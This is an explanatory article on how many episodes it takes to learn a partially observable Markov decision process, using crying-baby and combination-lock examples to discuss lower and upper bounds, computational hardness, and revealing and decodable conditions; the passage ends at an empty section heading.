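# How many samples it takes to learn a partially observable Markov decision process

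## What is a POMDP, and what does it mean to learn one?

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step on a system whose true state it never sees. At each step the agent receives an observation, a signal whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces the model to Karl Johan Åström's 1965 work and, for problems with a fixed number of steps, to Smallwood and Sondik's 1973 work. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected that operations research to artificial intelligence. It opens with the example of a robot finding its way through office corridors, some of which look alike.

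Kaelbling and her co-authors assume that the agent already has a complete and correct model of the system, and ask how it should plan. Learning is harder because the agent starts without knowing the model's probabilities and has to find a good way of acting by trial and error. The number of tries this takes depends on how large the system is and how much the observations reveal about its hidden state.

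A parent with a baby makes a small example. It comes from the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, and the numbers here follow the page *Crying Baby*. The baby is either hungry or sated, and the parent cannot tell which. Every hour the parent hears crying or quiet, and then either feeds the baby or ignores it. (The textbook has a third action, singing, which changes how likely a hungry baby is to cry. Without it the observation depends on the hidden state alone, as learning theory usually assumes.)

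The *transition kernel* gives the probabilities of the next hidden state for each current state and action. Feeding always leads to a sated baby. A hungry baby that the parent ignores stays hungry, and a sated one becomes hungry with probability 0.1. The *emission matrix* gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, with a row for every observation and a column for every state:

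| | hungry | sated |
|---|---|---|
| crying | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| quiet | 0.2 | 0.9 |

*Rewards* define the agent's goal. In the textbook, the parent loses 10 points for each hour the baby is hungry and 5 for each feeding. A parent who saw the 10-point penalty would know the baby was hungry, so learning theorists adjust this setup slightly. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) makes the reward a known function of the observation, which here would mean penalizing crying instead of hunger.

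An *episode* is one complete run, and its number of steps is the *horizon*. Each episode begins in a state drawn independently from a fixed distribution. At each step, the state produces an observation, the agent picks an action and collects a reward, and the next state is drawn from the kernel. The kernel and the emission matrix may differ from one step to the next. For example, the baby may be more likely to become hungry at four in the morning than at midnight. S, A, O and H are the numbers of hidden states, actions, observations and steps. In the baby example, S = 2, A = 2, O = 2 and, for an eight-hour night with one step per hour, H = 8.

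### Histories and beliefs

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the state, so the best action depends only on the current state and the step. But a parent who reacted only to the latest sound would do worse than one who also considered what happened earlier.

Suppose the parent feeds the baby at midnight, so that it is certainly sated, and then ignores it. By one o'clock the baby is hungry with probability 0.1. If it cries then, the probability that it is hungry and crying is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability that it is sated and crying is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the chance of hunger rises to 0.08/0.17, or 47 percent. If it is quiet, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Suppose the parent ignores the baby for another hour and it cries at two o'clock. The chance of hunger is now 90 percent if it also cried at one, and 53 percent if it was quiet at one. The latest sound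 is the same in both cases, so a parent without memory has to treat them alike.

The probabilities that the parent has been updating are a *belief*, a distribution over the hidden states given everything seen and done so far. The general rule for the new belief b′ after action a and observation o is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) · b(s),

where the sum carries the old belief through the transition kernel, the first factor weighs each state by how well it explains the observation, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the belief is a *sufficient statistic* for the history: once the agent has it, no further detail about the past helps. The single most probable state would be too little to remember, because an agent that is unsure may do best to look for information first, as a lost robot looks for a landmark.

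However, the update rule uses the kernel and the emission matrix, which a learner does not know. Until it estimates them, it cannot compute a belief and has only the raw history of observations and actions. A *policy* in a POMDP is therefore a rule that assigns an action to every possible history.

The running example from here on is a POMDP with S = 10 hidden states, A = 4 actions, O = 50 observations and H = 20 steps. It could model a machine with ten conditions of wear, four kinds of maintenance, a gauge with fifty readings and twenty shifts between overhauls. By the last step the agent has seen 20 observations and taken 19 actions, so there are 50^20 × 4^19, or about 2.6 × 10^45, possible histories.

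### Samples, regret and bounds

The learner knows S, A, O, H and the rewards. It plays one episode after another and may choose its policy for each based on the earlier ones. The *value* V(π) of a policy π is its average total reward per episode, and V* is the value of the best policy. A policy is *ε-optimal* if V* − V(π) ≤ ε. The *sample complexity* of an algorithm is the number of episodes it needs to output an ε-optimal policy with high probability, at least 1 − δ. Theorists call this guarantee "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where δ corresponds to "probably" and ε to "approximately".

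The meaning of ε depends on the scale of the rewards. In *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) cap the total reward of an episode at 1, a common convention for POMDPs. The running example uses ε = 0.1, which on that scale allows a loss of a tenth of the largest possible total reward.

*Regret* is the sum of V* − V(π_t) over T episodes, where π_t is the policy the learner played in episode t. Unlike sample complexity, it includes the losses from bad episodes during learning. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, suggests regret for settings that tolerate occasional mistakes over a long run, and PAC guarantees for cases like a clinical trial, where someone must certify a policy before relying on it.

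A regret bound implies a sample complexity bound and vice versa, but the second conversion is looser. If regret grows like C√T, where C depends on the problem, the average loss per episode is C/√T. Picking one of the T policies at random then gives a loss of at most ε on average once T reaches C²/ε². Conversely, if an algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy in C/ε² episodes, it can lose up to 1 in each of those episodes and up to ε in each of the rest, for a total of about C/ε² + εT. Choosing ε to balance the two terms gives a regret of order C^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which grows faster than √T.

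Results about either quantity are upper bounds or lower bounds. An *upper bound* is a number of samples that is enough for a particular algorithm on every problem in a class. A *lower bound* is a number that every algorithm needs on at least one problem in the class, usually one built to be hard, so most problems in the class may still be easier. When the two bounds match, they settle how many samples the worst case requires, and theorists call the rate *minimax-optimal*.

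Both kinds of bound use notation that omits constant factors. O(f) means at most a constant times f, Ω(f) means at least a constant times f, and Θ(f) means both, so S²A and 500·S²A count as the same rate. A tilde, as in Õ(f), means that logarithmic factors are omitted too, so 1/ε² and log(1/ε)/ε² also count as the same rate. The O in this notation is unrelated to the number of observations, which the literature also writes as O.

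### The fully observable benchmark

If the learner could see the state, the question of how many samples it needs would be nearly settled. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about SAH³/ε² episodes suffice for every accuracy ε when the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the number of steps per episode.

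*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case. The hard instance in the proof shows where the factors come from. The agent begins in a waiting state and chooses when to leave it. It then walks down a tree to one of roughly S leaves and takes one of A actions there. A coin flip sends it to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for a number of steps proportional to H, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. The probability of reaching the good state is 1/2 for every combination of departure time, leaf and action except one, for which it is slightly higher, 1/2 + ε′.

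There are about HSA combinations of step, state and action, and each episode tests one of them. Telling a coin with bias ε′ from a fair one takes about 1/ε′² flips. An agent that misses the right combination loses about Hε′ in value, so to lose no more than ε it has to detect a bias of ε′ = ε/H, which takes about H²/ε² flips per combination. Testing all HSA combinations therefore takes about SAH³/ε² episodes. One factor of H arises because the right combination includes a particular step, so the lower bound drops to SAH²/ε² if the kernel has to be the same at every step.

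Dividing all rewards by H, so that an episode's total reward is at most 1, changes SAH³/ε² to SAH/ε². For the running example, that is 10 × 4 × 20 / 0.01, or 80,000 episodes. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) still cites this rate as minimax-optimal.

The figure of 80,000 is useful for comparison with other rates, but it is a poor forecast because the tilde hides logarithmic factors, which can be large. The regret theorem of Zhang and colleagues contains the factor log⁵(SAHK/δ), where K is the number of episodes, and converting regret into a sample count multiplies the count by this factor. With a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the factor is about seven million. The true number of samples needed is probably far smaller than this implies, since such factors tend to come from the proof technique.

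### Counting the unknowns

What should happen to this benchmark when the state disappears from view? A natural first guess is to count what the learner does not know. At each step the transition kernel has S next-state probabilities for each of the SA pairs of state and action, which makes S²A numbers. The emission matrix has SO. Over H steps the total is about

H(S²A + SO),

and for the running example it is 20 × (400 + 500) = 18,000. The exact number of free parameters is 16,649, because probabilities have to add up to one and no transition follows the last step.

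This count also limits how many representative models are needed for every tabular POMDP of a given size to lie close to one of them. Tabular POMDPs are those with finite tables of probabilities and no further structure. Chen, Bai and Mei (2022) show in *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* that the logarithm of the number of representatives is at most about H(S²A + SO), up to logarithmic factors. The same bound holds for the log-bracketing number, a closely related measure used to analyze learning algorithms.

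Estimating the bias of a coin to within ε takes about 1/ε² flips, and estimating a whole distribution over O outcomes takes about O/ε² samples. In ordinary statistical problems, picking out the right one among N candidate models takes about log N/ε² samples. A newcomer could reasonably expect the same rule to hold for POMDPs, in which case the running example would need about 18,000/0.01, or 1.8 million, episodes. That is many more than 80,000, but far fewer than we would need if we treated every history as a separate state. The system would then be fully observable and the benchmark would apply, but with some 10^45 states instead of ten.

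The fully observable case even suggests that the parameter count overestimates the number of samples needed. In that case, the transition kernel has HS²A = 8,000 entries in the running example, while the benchmark grows only with HSA = 800. Zhang and colleagues point out that a sample size linear in S is enough, although the size of the kernel grows with S². The learner doesn't need accurate estimates of individual entries, because choosing an action depends on the average future reward after it, which is a single number for each state, action and step.

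This reasoning does not carry over directly to POMDPs. In an MDP, a learner estimates an entry of the kernel by counting how often a given state and action led to a given next state. In a POMDP, the learner never finds out which state it was in, so it cannot count these transitions. The log N/ε² rule has a similar problem, because it assumes that different models produce data that look different. Two POMDPs can produce identical observations under almost every policy and still have different best policies. Jin and colleagues use this fact to construct, for any algorithm, a POMDP with a small constant number of states and observations on which the algorithm needs on the order of A^(H−1) episodes.

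## Why can a POMDP with two hidden states need exponentially many samples?

The simplest POMDP that takes exponentially many episodes to learn works like a combination lock. It has two hidden states, good and bad, and a secret sequence of actions, one for each step except the last. Every episode starts in the good state, and the system stays there as long as the agent takes the secret action at each step. Any other action sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. Before the last step, the agent receives the same blank observation in both states. At the last step, H, it sees "open" in the good state, with a reward of 1, or "shut" in the bad state, with no reward.

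The agent takes H − 1 actions before the final observation, so there are A^(H−1) possible sequences, and exactly one opens the lock. The blank observations give the agent no information to act on, so each episode tests one sequence. A wrong sequence ends in "shut" wherever the mistake occurs, so a failure rules out only that sequence. If the secret is equally likely to be any of the sequences, a learner that has tried n different ones has found it with probability n/A^(H−1), however it chose them.

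The running example has A = 4 and H = 20, so there are 4^19, or about 2.7 × 10^11, sequences. For an even chance of finding the right one, a learner has to try half of them, which would take more than 4,000 years at one episode per second. The running example has eight more states and 47 more observations than the lock uses, but they do not help in the worst case, because a POMDP of that size can be a lock whose extra states and observations never occur.

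If the agent could see the state, the same lock would be easy to learn. The agent would try actions at the first step until the system stayed in the good state, then do the same at the second step, and so on. There are at most three wrong actions at each of 19 steps, so it would know the whole combination after at most 57 failed episodes.

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, analyze a noisy version of the lock. The right sequence gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and every other sequence does so with probability 1/2. Finding the right sequence is the same problem as picking the best of A^(H−1) slot machines when one pays slightly more often than the rest, and testing each machine takes on the order of 1/ε² plays. They prove that with fewer than A^(H−1)/(72ε²) episodes, every algorithm has, on some lock, at least a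 one in three chance of failing to find the right sequence. (In their version the reward also depends on an action at step H, so the exponent is H.) For the running example with ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3.8 × 10^11 episodes.

### Few unknowns, many samples

Once an agent knows that the system is a lock, it has only the combination left to learn, which in the running example is 38 bits of information. There are N = 4^19 candidate models, so the log N/ε² rule from ordinary statistics gives an estimate of about 2,600 episodes. Learning the noisy lock takes more than a hundred million times as many. The rule fails because two locks with different combinations produce different data only when the agent plays one of the two combinations.

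The lock is hard to learn even though its transitions are deterministic and the best policy needs no memory, since it ignores the observations and plays a fixed sequence of actions. An agent that knew the transition kernel would always know the state, because it would know the starting state and the effect of each action. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that the bound still holds if the learner receives beforehand a list of policies that look only at the current observation and include the best one. The list has one policy for every possible combination, so it doesn't rule any out.

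More informative observations do not necessarily help, because they may not distinguish good states from bad ones. Jin and colleagues build a lock with four hidden states, two good and two bad. Before the last step, one observation appears in the first good state and the first bad state, and another appears in the second good state and the second bad state. Each observation rules out half of the states. But at each step the system moves at random between the two states of its kind, so the agent learns whether it is in a first or a second state but never whether that state is good or bad. Jin and colleagues then split one of the observations into four equally likely ones, so that there are more observations than states, and the lock is as hard as before. In the running example, a gauge with fifty readings is no better than a blank one if all fifty are equally likely in both the good and the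 bad state.

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) treats such cases as pathological and excludes them with a "revealing" condition, which requires the observations to distinguish mixtures of hidden states. Later lower bounds use a subtler lock, in which a few special actions reveal something about the state.

### Random actions are enough

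A learner can roughly match the lock's lower bound on samples in every POMDP by acting at random and using the same data to evaluate many policies. Kearns, Mansour and Ng showed how in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (1999). The agent picks every action uniformly at random and records what happens. To evaluate a deterministic policy, the learner keeps only the episodes in which the random actions match what that policy would have done at every step. These episodes have the same distribution as episodes in which the agent followed the policy, so their average reward is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value.

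In the crying baby example, one such policy is to feed the baby after crying and ignore it after quiet. An eight-hour night contains seven decisions that affect a later observation, and each random decision matches the policy with probability 1/2. One random night in 2^7 = 128 therefore matches the policy on all seven, and 12,800 random nights give about a hundred matches. The same nights give about a hundred matches for the policy of feeding every hour, and for any other deterministic policy. A night can match both of these policies, for example if the baby cried every hour and the parent always fed it.

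Because of this reuse, the number of episodes grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. For n deterministic policies and two actions, Kearns and colleagues prove that

m > 2^(H+3) · (V_max/ε)² · log(2n/δ)

random episodes suffice to estimate all n values to within ε at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. V_max is the largest possible total reward. The number of hidden states does not appear, and the proof would work even if there were infinitely many. To handle more actions, they encode each action as a string of binary choices, which turns 2^H into A^H.

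Their bound for infinite classes of policies replaces log n with a multiple of the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of histories on which the class can produce every possible assignment of the two actions. This bound is looser, with (2^H)² in place of 2^H. They also consider a simulator that the learner can restart from any hidden state, which lets them build trees that branch on both actions at every step. A full tree has about 2^H nodes, so the total amount of simulated experience is similar.

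To find a near-optimal policy for an arbitrary POMDP, the learner needs a list that is certain to contain one. Listing every policy would be wasteful. In the running example there are some 10^43 histories after which the agent has to choose an action, and log n would be about that large. But the learner knows S, A and O, and Kearns and colleagues point out that restricting the possible models also restricts the policies worth considering. It is enough to take the best policy for each of the representative POMDPs described earlier. The logarithm of their number is about H(S²A + SO), up to logarithmic factors. Combining the two results, with total reward at most 1, gives a sufficient number of episodes of about

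A^(H−1) · H(S²A + SO)/ε².

For the running example this is 5 × 10^17. The noisy lock gives a lower bound of order A^(H−1)/ε², so the two bounds have the same exponential factor and differ only by the parameter count, which is 18,000 here. In the worst case, careful exploration can therefore reduce the number of samples by at most a polynomial factor compared with random play.

Both bounds assume that the agent can start afresh after every episode. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2005) studies an agent that has a single uninterrupted run and wants a high average reward. The paper assumes that for any two hidden states, some policy can get from one to the other. Then a long enough sequence of random actions, stopped at a random time, leaves the system in roughly the same distribution over hidden states wherever it started, and repeating the sequence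 shrinks the remaining difference exponentially. The agent can use these sequences as approximate resets, both while exploring and while playing the best policy it has found so far.

Even-Dar and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to come within 2ε of the best average reward is polynomial in A, O and the length of a reset, but exponential in the horizon time, which is the number of steps the best policy takes to get within ε of its long-run average. As with episodes, the number of states does not appear in the bound. But the exponential is much larger than A^H, because their algorithm estimates the probability of every possible history of length t, and the analysis uses on the order of (AO)^(4t)/ε² trials to do this. With the running example's numbers and t = 20, that is about 10^186 trials. The theorem is therefore useful mainly as a proof that learning without resets is possible.

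### Samples and computation

All of these sample counts are for a learner with unlimited computation. A problem that needs few samples can still need an infeasible amount of computation, and vice versa. The lock needs little computation but an infeasible number of samples. A computer given its transition kernel could read off the combination immediately, so all of the difficulty lies in collecting data.

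Planning in a known POMDP is the opposite case, since it requires no data. When the agent sees the state, an algorithm can compute the best policy in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the agent does not. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem would give one for every problem in PSPACE, including all the NP-complete problems, so most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, although nobody has proved it. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several variants of the planning problem, even polynomial-time algorithms that guarantee a policy within a constant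 factor or a constant amount of the optimum either do not exist or are unlikely to.

Estimating a model can also be computationally hard, even with plenty of data. Mossel and Roch (2006) show this in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* using *learning parity with noise*, a standard problem in learning theory. Someone picks a secret subset of the n positions in a string of bits. Each sample consists of n random bits and a label, which records whether the number of ones in the secret positions is even or odd. With some fixed probability below 1/2, the label is flipped. The task is to predict the correct label for new strings in time polynomial in n.

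A hidden Markov model, a POMDP in which the agent has no choice of action, can generate such samples with only four hidden states. The state has to record the current bit and whether the number of ones so far in the secret positions is even or odd. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) points out that the probabilities of future observations depend on the past bits only through that parity.

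*Algorithmic Polarization for Hidden Markov Models* (2018) notes that a number of samples proportional to n is enough to determine the secret, but that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for finding it from polynomially many samples. With n = 38 there are 2^38 possible subsets, as many as there are combinations of the running example's lock. If one label in ten is wrong, about 150 samples are enough, because a wrong subset disagrees with about half of the labels and the right one with about a tenth. Each sample tests all 2^38 candidates at once, whereas an episode with the lock tests only one. But the obvious way to use the samples is to check every subset in turn, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional bit.

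Mossel and Roch show that learning hidden Markov models in general is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, which is conjectured to be hard. Jin and colleagues caution that this does not immediately imply that finding a good policy is hard, because an agent may be able to act well without an accurate model. The hardness also depends on the transition matrices. In the parity model, they all have determinant zero, so each transition maps some different distributions over states to the same distribution. Mossel and Roch give a polynomial-time algorithm for learning hidden Markov models whose determinants are not too close to zero and in which no state is too rare.

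## What must the observations reveal for learning to be affordable?

A combination lock is hard to learn because its good and bad states look the same until the last step. A condition that makes learning possible with a reasonable number of samples has to rule this out. It is not enough to require that any two hidden states differ in the probability of some observation.

Suppose the baby from the earlier example can also be teething, in which case it teethes all night and cries with probability 0.45 every hour, whatever the parent does. The three states have different crying probabilities: 0.8 when hungry, 0.1 when sated and 0.45 when teething. But a baby that is equally likely to be hungry or sated also cries with probability (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45. The parent cannot distinguish these two situations by whether the baby cries at a given hour, however many nights they record, and feeding helps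 in only one of them.

When a POMDP has a fixed starting state and deterministic transitions, it is enough for every two states to differ in their observation probabilities. Jin and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose sample count depends on the smallest distance between the observation probabilities of any two states. Each sequence of actions leads to one particular state, so the agent can repeat the sequence and sample that state's observations as often as it likes. With random transitions, the agent usually faces a probability distribution over states instead. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) shows that planning in such POMDPs can take exponential time even when the model is known and every pair of states is well separated. This result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard logic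 puzzles are to solve.

### Telling mixtures apart

Liu and colleagues therefore require that any two mixtures of hidden states with no state in common produce different distributions over observations. This is equivalent to requiring that the emission matrix E have rank S, the number of hidden states.

A mixture ν produces the observation distribution Eν. If the rank is below S, there is a nonzero vector z with Ez = 0. Split z into its positive entries z⁺ and the absolute values of its negative entries z⁻, so that Ez⁺ = Ez⁻. Every column of E sums to one, so multiplying by E preserves the sum of a vector's entries, and z⁺ and z⁻ have the same sum. Dividing both by that sum gives two mixtures that share no state but produce the same observation distribution. In the teething example, z is (1/2, 1/2, −1). Conversely, if the rank is S, then Ez = 0 only for z = 0, so different mixtures always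 produce different observation distributions, whether or not they share states.

Rank is all or nothing, but how many samples a learner needs depends on how different the observations are. The standard measure is the smallest singular value of E, which is the largest number α such that

‖Ex‖₂ ≥ α‖x‖₂ for every vector x,

where ‖x‖₂ is the Euclidean length. The rank is S exactly when α is above zero. Jin and colleagues used this condition for undercomplete POMDPs, which have at most as many states as observations. Liu and colleagues call a POMDP *α-weakly revealing* if the inequality holds at every step of the episode. They chose "weakly" because the observations only have to carry some information about the state, and need not give it away.

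The smallest example has two states and two observations:

| | state 1 | state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| observation 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| observation 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1) gives (1, 1) again. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.2, −0.2), which is a fifth as long. These two vectors are perpendicular and every other vector is a combination of them, so the smallest singular value is α = 0.2.

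The vector (1, −1) is the difference between being certain of state 1 and being certain of state 2. Any difference between two beliefs is a multiple of it, so every such difference is a fifth as large in the observation probabilities. Suppose the learner must determine whether an action makes state 1 more likely by 0.1. If it could see the state, it would need about 1/0.1² = 100 episodes to detect this shift. The probability of observation 1 shifts by only 0.02, which takes about 1/0.02² = 2,500 episodes to detect. Hiding the state therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by 1/α² = 25.

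If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 instead, then α = 0.02 and 1/α² = 2,500, so detecting the shift takes about 250,000 episodes. Both matrices have full rank, but learning from the second takes a hundred times as many samples. The factor 1/α² also appears in the bounds for whole POMDPs.

### Other ways to measure it

Golowich and colleagues use a closely related condition called *γ-observability*. For any two mixtures b and b′, and at every step,

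‖Eb − Eb′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁,

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. They take it from a 2007 paper by Even-Dar and colleagues, who called it the "value of observation". Their example is a noisy sensor that shows the true state with probability 1/2 and otherwise a state picked at random, which gives γ = 1/2. They argue that the condition is reasonable because it says nothing about the transitions. The dynamics of a system are often beyond anyone's control, while an engineer can often add sensors or buy better ones. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, build a learning algorithm on the same condition.

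Liu and colleagues prove that if α and γ are the largest constants for which the two conditions hold, then

α/√S ≤ γ ≤ 4√O · α.

The left half holds because the ℓ₁ length of a vector, the sum in the definition of γ, is at least its Euclidean length and, for a vector with S entries, at most √S times its Euclidean length. So ‖E(b − b′)‖₁ ≥ ‖E(b − b′)‖₂ ≥ α‖b − b′‖₂ ≥ (α/√S)‖b − b′‖₁. Together, the two halves imply that the two conditions hold for the same POMDPs, but converting a bound from one constant to the other can make it much larger. In the running example, with 10 states and 50 observations, 1/γ² can be up to 10 times as large as 1/α², and 1/α² can be up to 800 times as large as 1/γ².

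Chen and colleagues, in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, measure the same thing through a matrix that turns observation distributions back into mixtures of states. Their α is one divided by the largest factor by which this matrix can magnify an error, measured in the ℓ₁ norm when the condition concerns a single step. The matrix has to work only for mixtures that the transitions from the previous step can produce, so the condition ignores states that the system cannot be in. They note that the choice of norm changes the exact polynomial but not whether a polynomial number of samples is enough.

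The table compares the three constants. For the third it assumes that the transitions put no limit on the possible mixtures.

| Emission matrix | Smallest singular value | γ | Chen and colleagues' α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crying baby (hungry or sated) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 against 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.51 against 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Noisy sensor, 10 states | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
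| Gauge with 5 readings reserved for each of 10 states | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a single reading identifies the state with certainty, and the second and third constants equal 1, their maximum. The singular value is only 0.45 because each state spreads its probability evenly over five readings, and a vector with five entries of 1/5 has Euclidean length 1/√5. More readings per state would lower it further without making anything harder to learn.

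### More states than observations

A matrix with O rows has rank at most O, so if there are more states than observations, two different mixtures of states must produce the same distribution of observations. No single-step condition can then hold, however good the sensor is. The teething baby example has this problem, with three states and two sounds.

Liu and colleagues get around the limit by considering several observations in a row. Their *m-step emission-action matrix* for step h has one column for each hidden state and one row for each combination of m − 1 actions and m observations. Each entry is the probability of seeing those observations if the system is in that state at step h and the agent takes those actions. For m = 1 this is just the emission matrix. In the running example with m = 2, it has 50² × 4 = 10,000 rows and 10 columns. A POMDP is *m-step α-weakly revealing* if the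 S-th largest singular value of this matrix is at least α at every step where at least m observations remain.

If the parent hears the baby, feeds it and listens again an hour later, the probabilities are:

| Sounds before and after feeding | hungry | sated | teething |
|---|---|---|---|
| crying, crying | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.2025 |
| crying, quiet | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.2475 |
| quiet, crying | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.2475 |
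| quiet, quiet | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.3025 |

The probability of crying at both hours is now 0.045 for an equal mixture of hungry and sated, and about 0.2 for teething. The three columns are linearly independent, and the smallest singular value is about 0.25.

The full two-step matrix also has four rows for ignoring the baby. Those rows alone have a smallest singular value of about 0.17, while the full matrix has 0.31. Adding rows never lowers this value, because the squared length of Mx, where M is the full matrix, is the sum of the squared lengths of the blocks' products with x. Liu and colleagues use this to show that one revealing sequence of actions at each step is enough, even if every other sequence reveals nothing. A single sequence can do this only if O^m ≥ S, so a system with two observations and ten states needs m to be at least 4. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood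 Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, state the multi-step condition in terms of one such sequence.

A natural example is an action that measures the hidden state. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) proves that a class of problems with such an action satisfies the two-step condition with α = 1, as long as the reward depends only on the part of the state that the agent can see. Measuring may reduce the reward, and the condition allows the revealing actions to be bad ones. The single-step case avoids this conflict between gathering information and earning reward because an informative observation follows every action.

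Chen and colleagues prove that every m-step revealing POMDP is also (m + 1)-step revealing, with a constant at least as large. Summing the probabilities of m + 1 observations over the last one gives the probabilities of the first m. If the constant is defined by singular values instead, it can drop, because spreading the same probability over more sequences shortens the probability vector's Euclidean length.

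The converse fails, for example in the blank combination lock. At the first step of a lock with H steps, the next H − 1 observations are blank in both states, so the (H − 1)-step condition does not hold. But the H-step condition holds with α ≥ 1, because the right combination ends in "open" from the good state and "shut" from the bad one. The condition requires only that this combination exists, not that the learner can find it. So when m is as large as the horizon, the condition admits POMDPs it was designed to exclude. It is useful when m is small, and the known bounds grow like A^m.

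### Conditions on the past

The revealing conditions concern how well *future* observations distinguish the current states. Other researchers have asked whether the past determines the state. In *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022) call a POMDP *m-step decodable* if the last m observations and the m − 1 actions between them always determine the current state, through a rule that the learner does not know. In their example, one image from a robot's camera shows where the robot is but not how fast it is moving, and a few recent images show both. Practitioners often rely on this when they give a system the last few frames of a video instead of one.

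With small tables of states and observations, decodability reduces the problem to a fully observable one, because the learner can treat each possible recent history as a state. There are up to O^m A^(m−1) such histories. In the running example with m = 2, that makes 10,000 states instead of 10. The fully observable benchmark rises from 80,000 episodes to 80 million, but it no longer grows exponentially with the horizon.

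The case m = 1 is called a *block MDP*. Each observation can come from only one state, as with the gauge in the last row of the earlier table, so an agent that knew the decoding rule could identify the state from the observation. Liu and colleagues note that block MDPs are single-step weakly revealing with α ≥ 1/√O. No two columns of the emission matrix have nonzero entries in the same row, so the columns are perpendicular and the singular values are their lengths. Each column's length is at least 1/√O, the length it would have if its probability were spread evenly over all O observations.

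Block MDPs are therefore a special case of both families, but for m ≥ 2 neither family contains the other. The matrix with 0.6 and 0.4 is single-step revealing, but no finite number of noisy observations determines the state with certainty, so in general the POMDP is not decodable for any small m. Conversely, suppose an agent sees one of three cards, then a blank observation, then a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 1 or 1/2 depending on the card. This game is two-step decodable because the last two observations always determine the state. It is not two-step revealing, because during the blank step the third card gives the same distribution over future observations as an equal mixture of the other two.

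Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, sort such classes of POMDPs by how strictly their assumptions limit the observations and how strictly they limit the transitions. Chen and colleagues, in *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability*, give one condition that covers both revealing and decodable POMDPs. Roughly, it bounds how much an error in predicting the next few observations can grow by the end of the episode.

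*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) uses "revealing" differently, for POMDPs in which each state sometimes produces an observation that no other state produces. Every such POMDP is single-step weakly revealing, with α at least the smallest probability with which a state produces its unique observation. The matrix with 0.6 and 0.4 does not meet this narrower definition, because both of its observations occur in both states.

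### What the conditions exclude

For small m, the m-step condition excludes long locks and any other system whose states stay indistinguishable for more than m steps. It also excludes some systems that may be easy to learn. If the gauge in the running example is switched off during the seventh shift, α is zero for the whole POMDP under the single-step condition, even if the gauge is perfect for the other nineteen shifts. The two-step condition may still hold, because the reading in the eighth shift carries information about the machine's condition in the seventh. Listing the same state twice under different names also violates every version of the condition, although merging the duplicates would change nothing.

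Many *latent MDPs*, which draw one of several MDPs at random at the start of each episode, are also not weakly revealing. The agent sees the state but not which MDP it is in, so each hidden state is a pair of an MDP and a state, and there are always more hidden states than observations. If two of the MDPs differ only in a part of the system that takes more than m steps to reach, the agent cannot tell them apart in m steps. Liu and colleagues note that some latent MDPs are weakly revealing, but neither class contains the other.

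The condition guarantees only that the learner can find a good policy. Jin and colleagues point out that their assumption does not guarantee that the learner can recover the transition kernel and emission matrix. For example, no data can show what happens in a state that the agent can never reach, and the agent does not need that information to act well. Zhang and colleagues study what is needed to recover the model itself, from one long run instead of many episodes. For POMDPs with more states than observations, they add several assumptions, including full-rank transition matrices and a different observation distribution for every state. Some POMDPs that satisfy all of these still require a number of observations exponential in S. In those POMDPs, the future distinguishes the states but the past hardly does, so the learner cannot start from sufficiently different mixtures of states.

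### What the learner has to know

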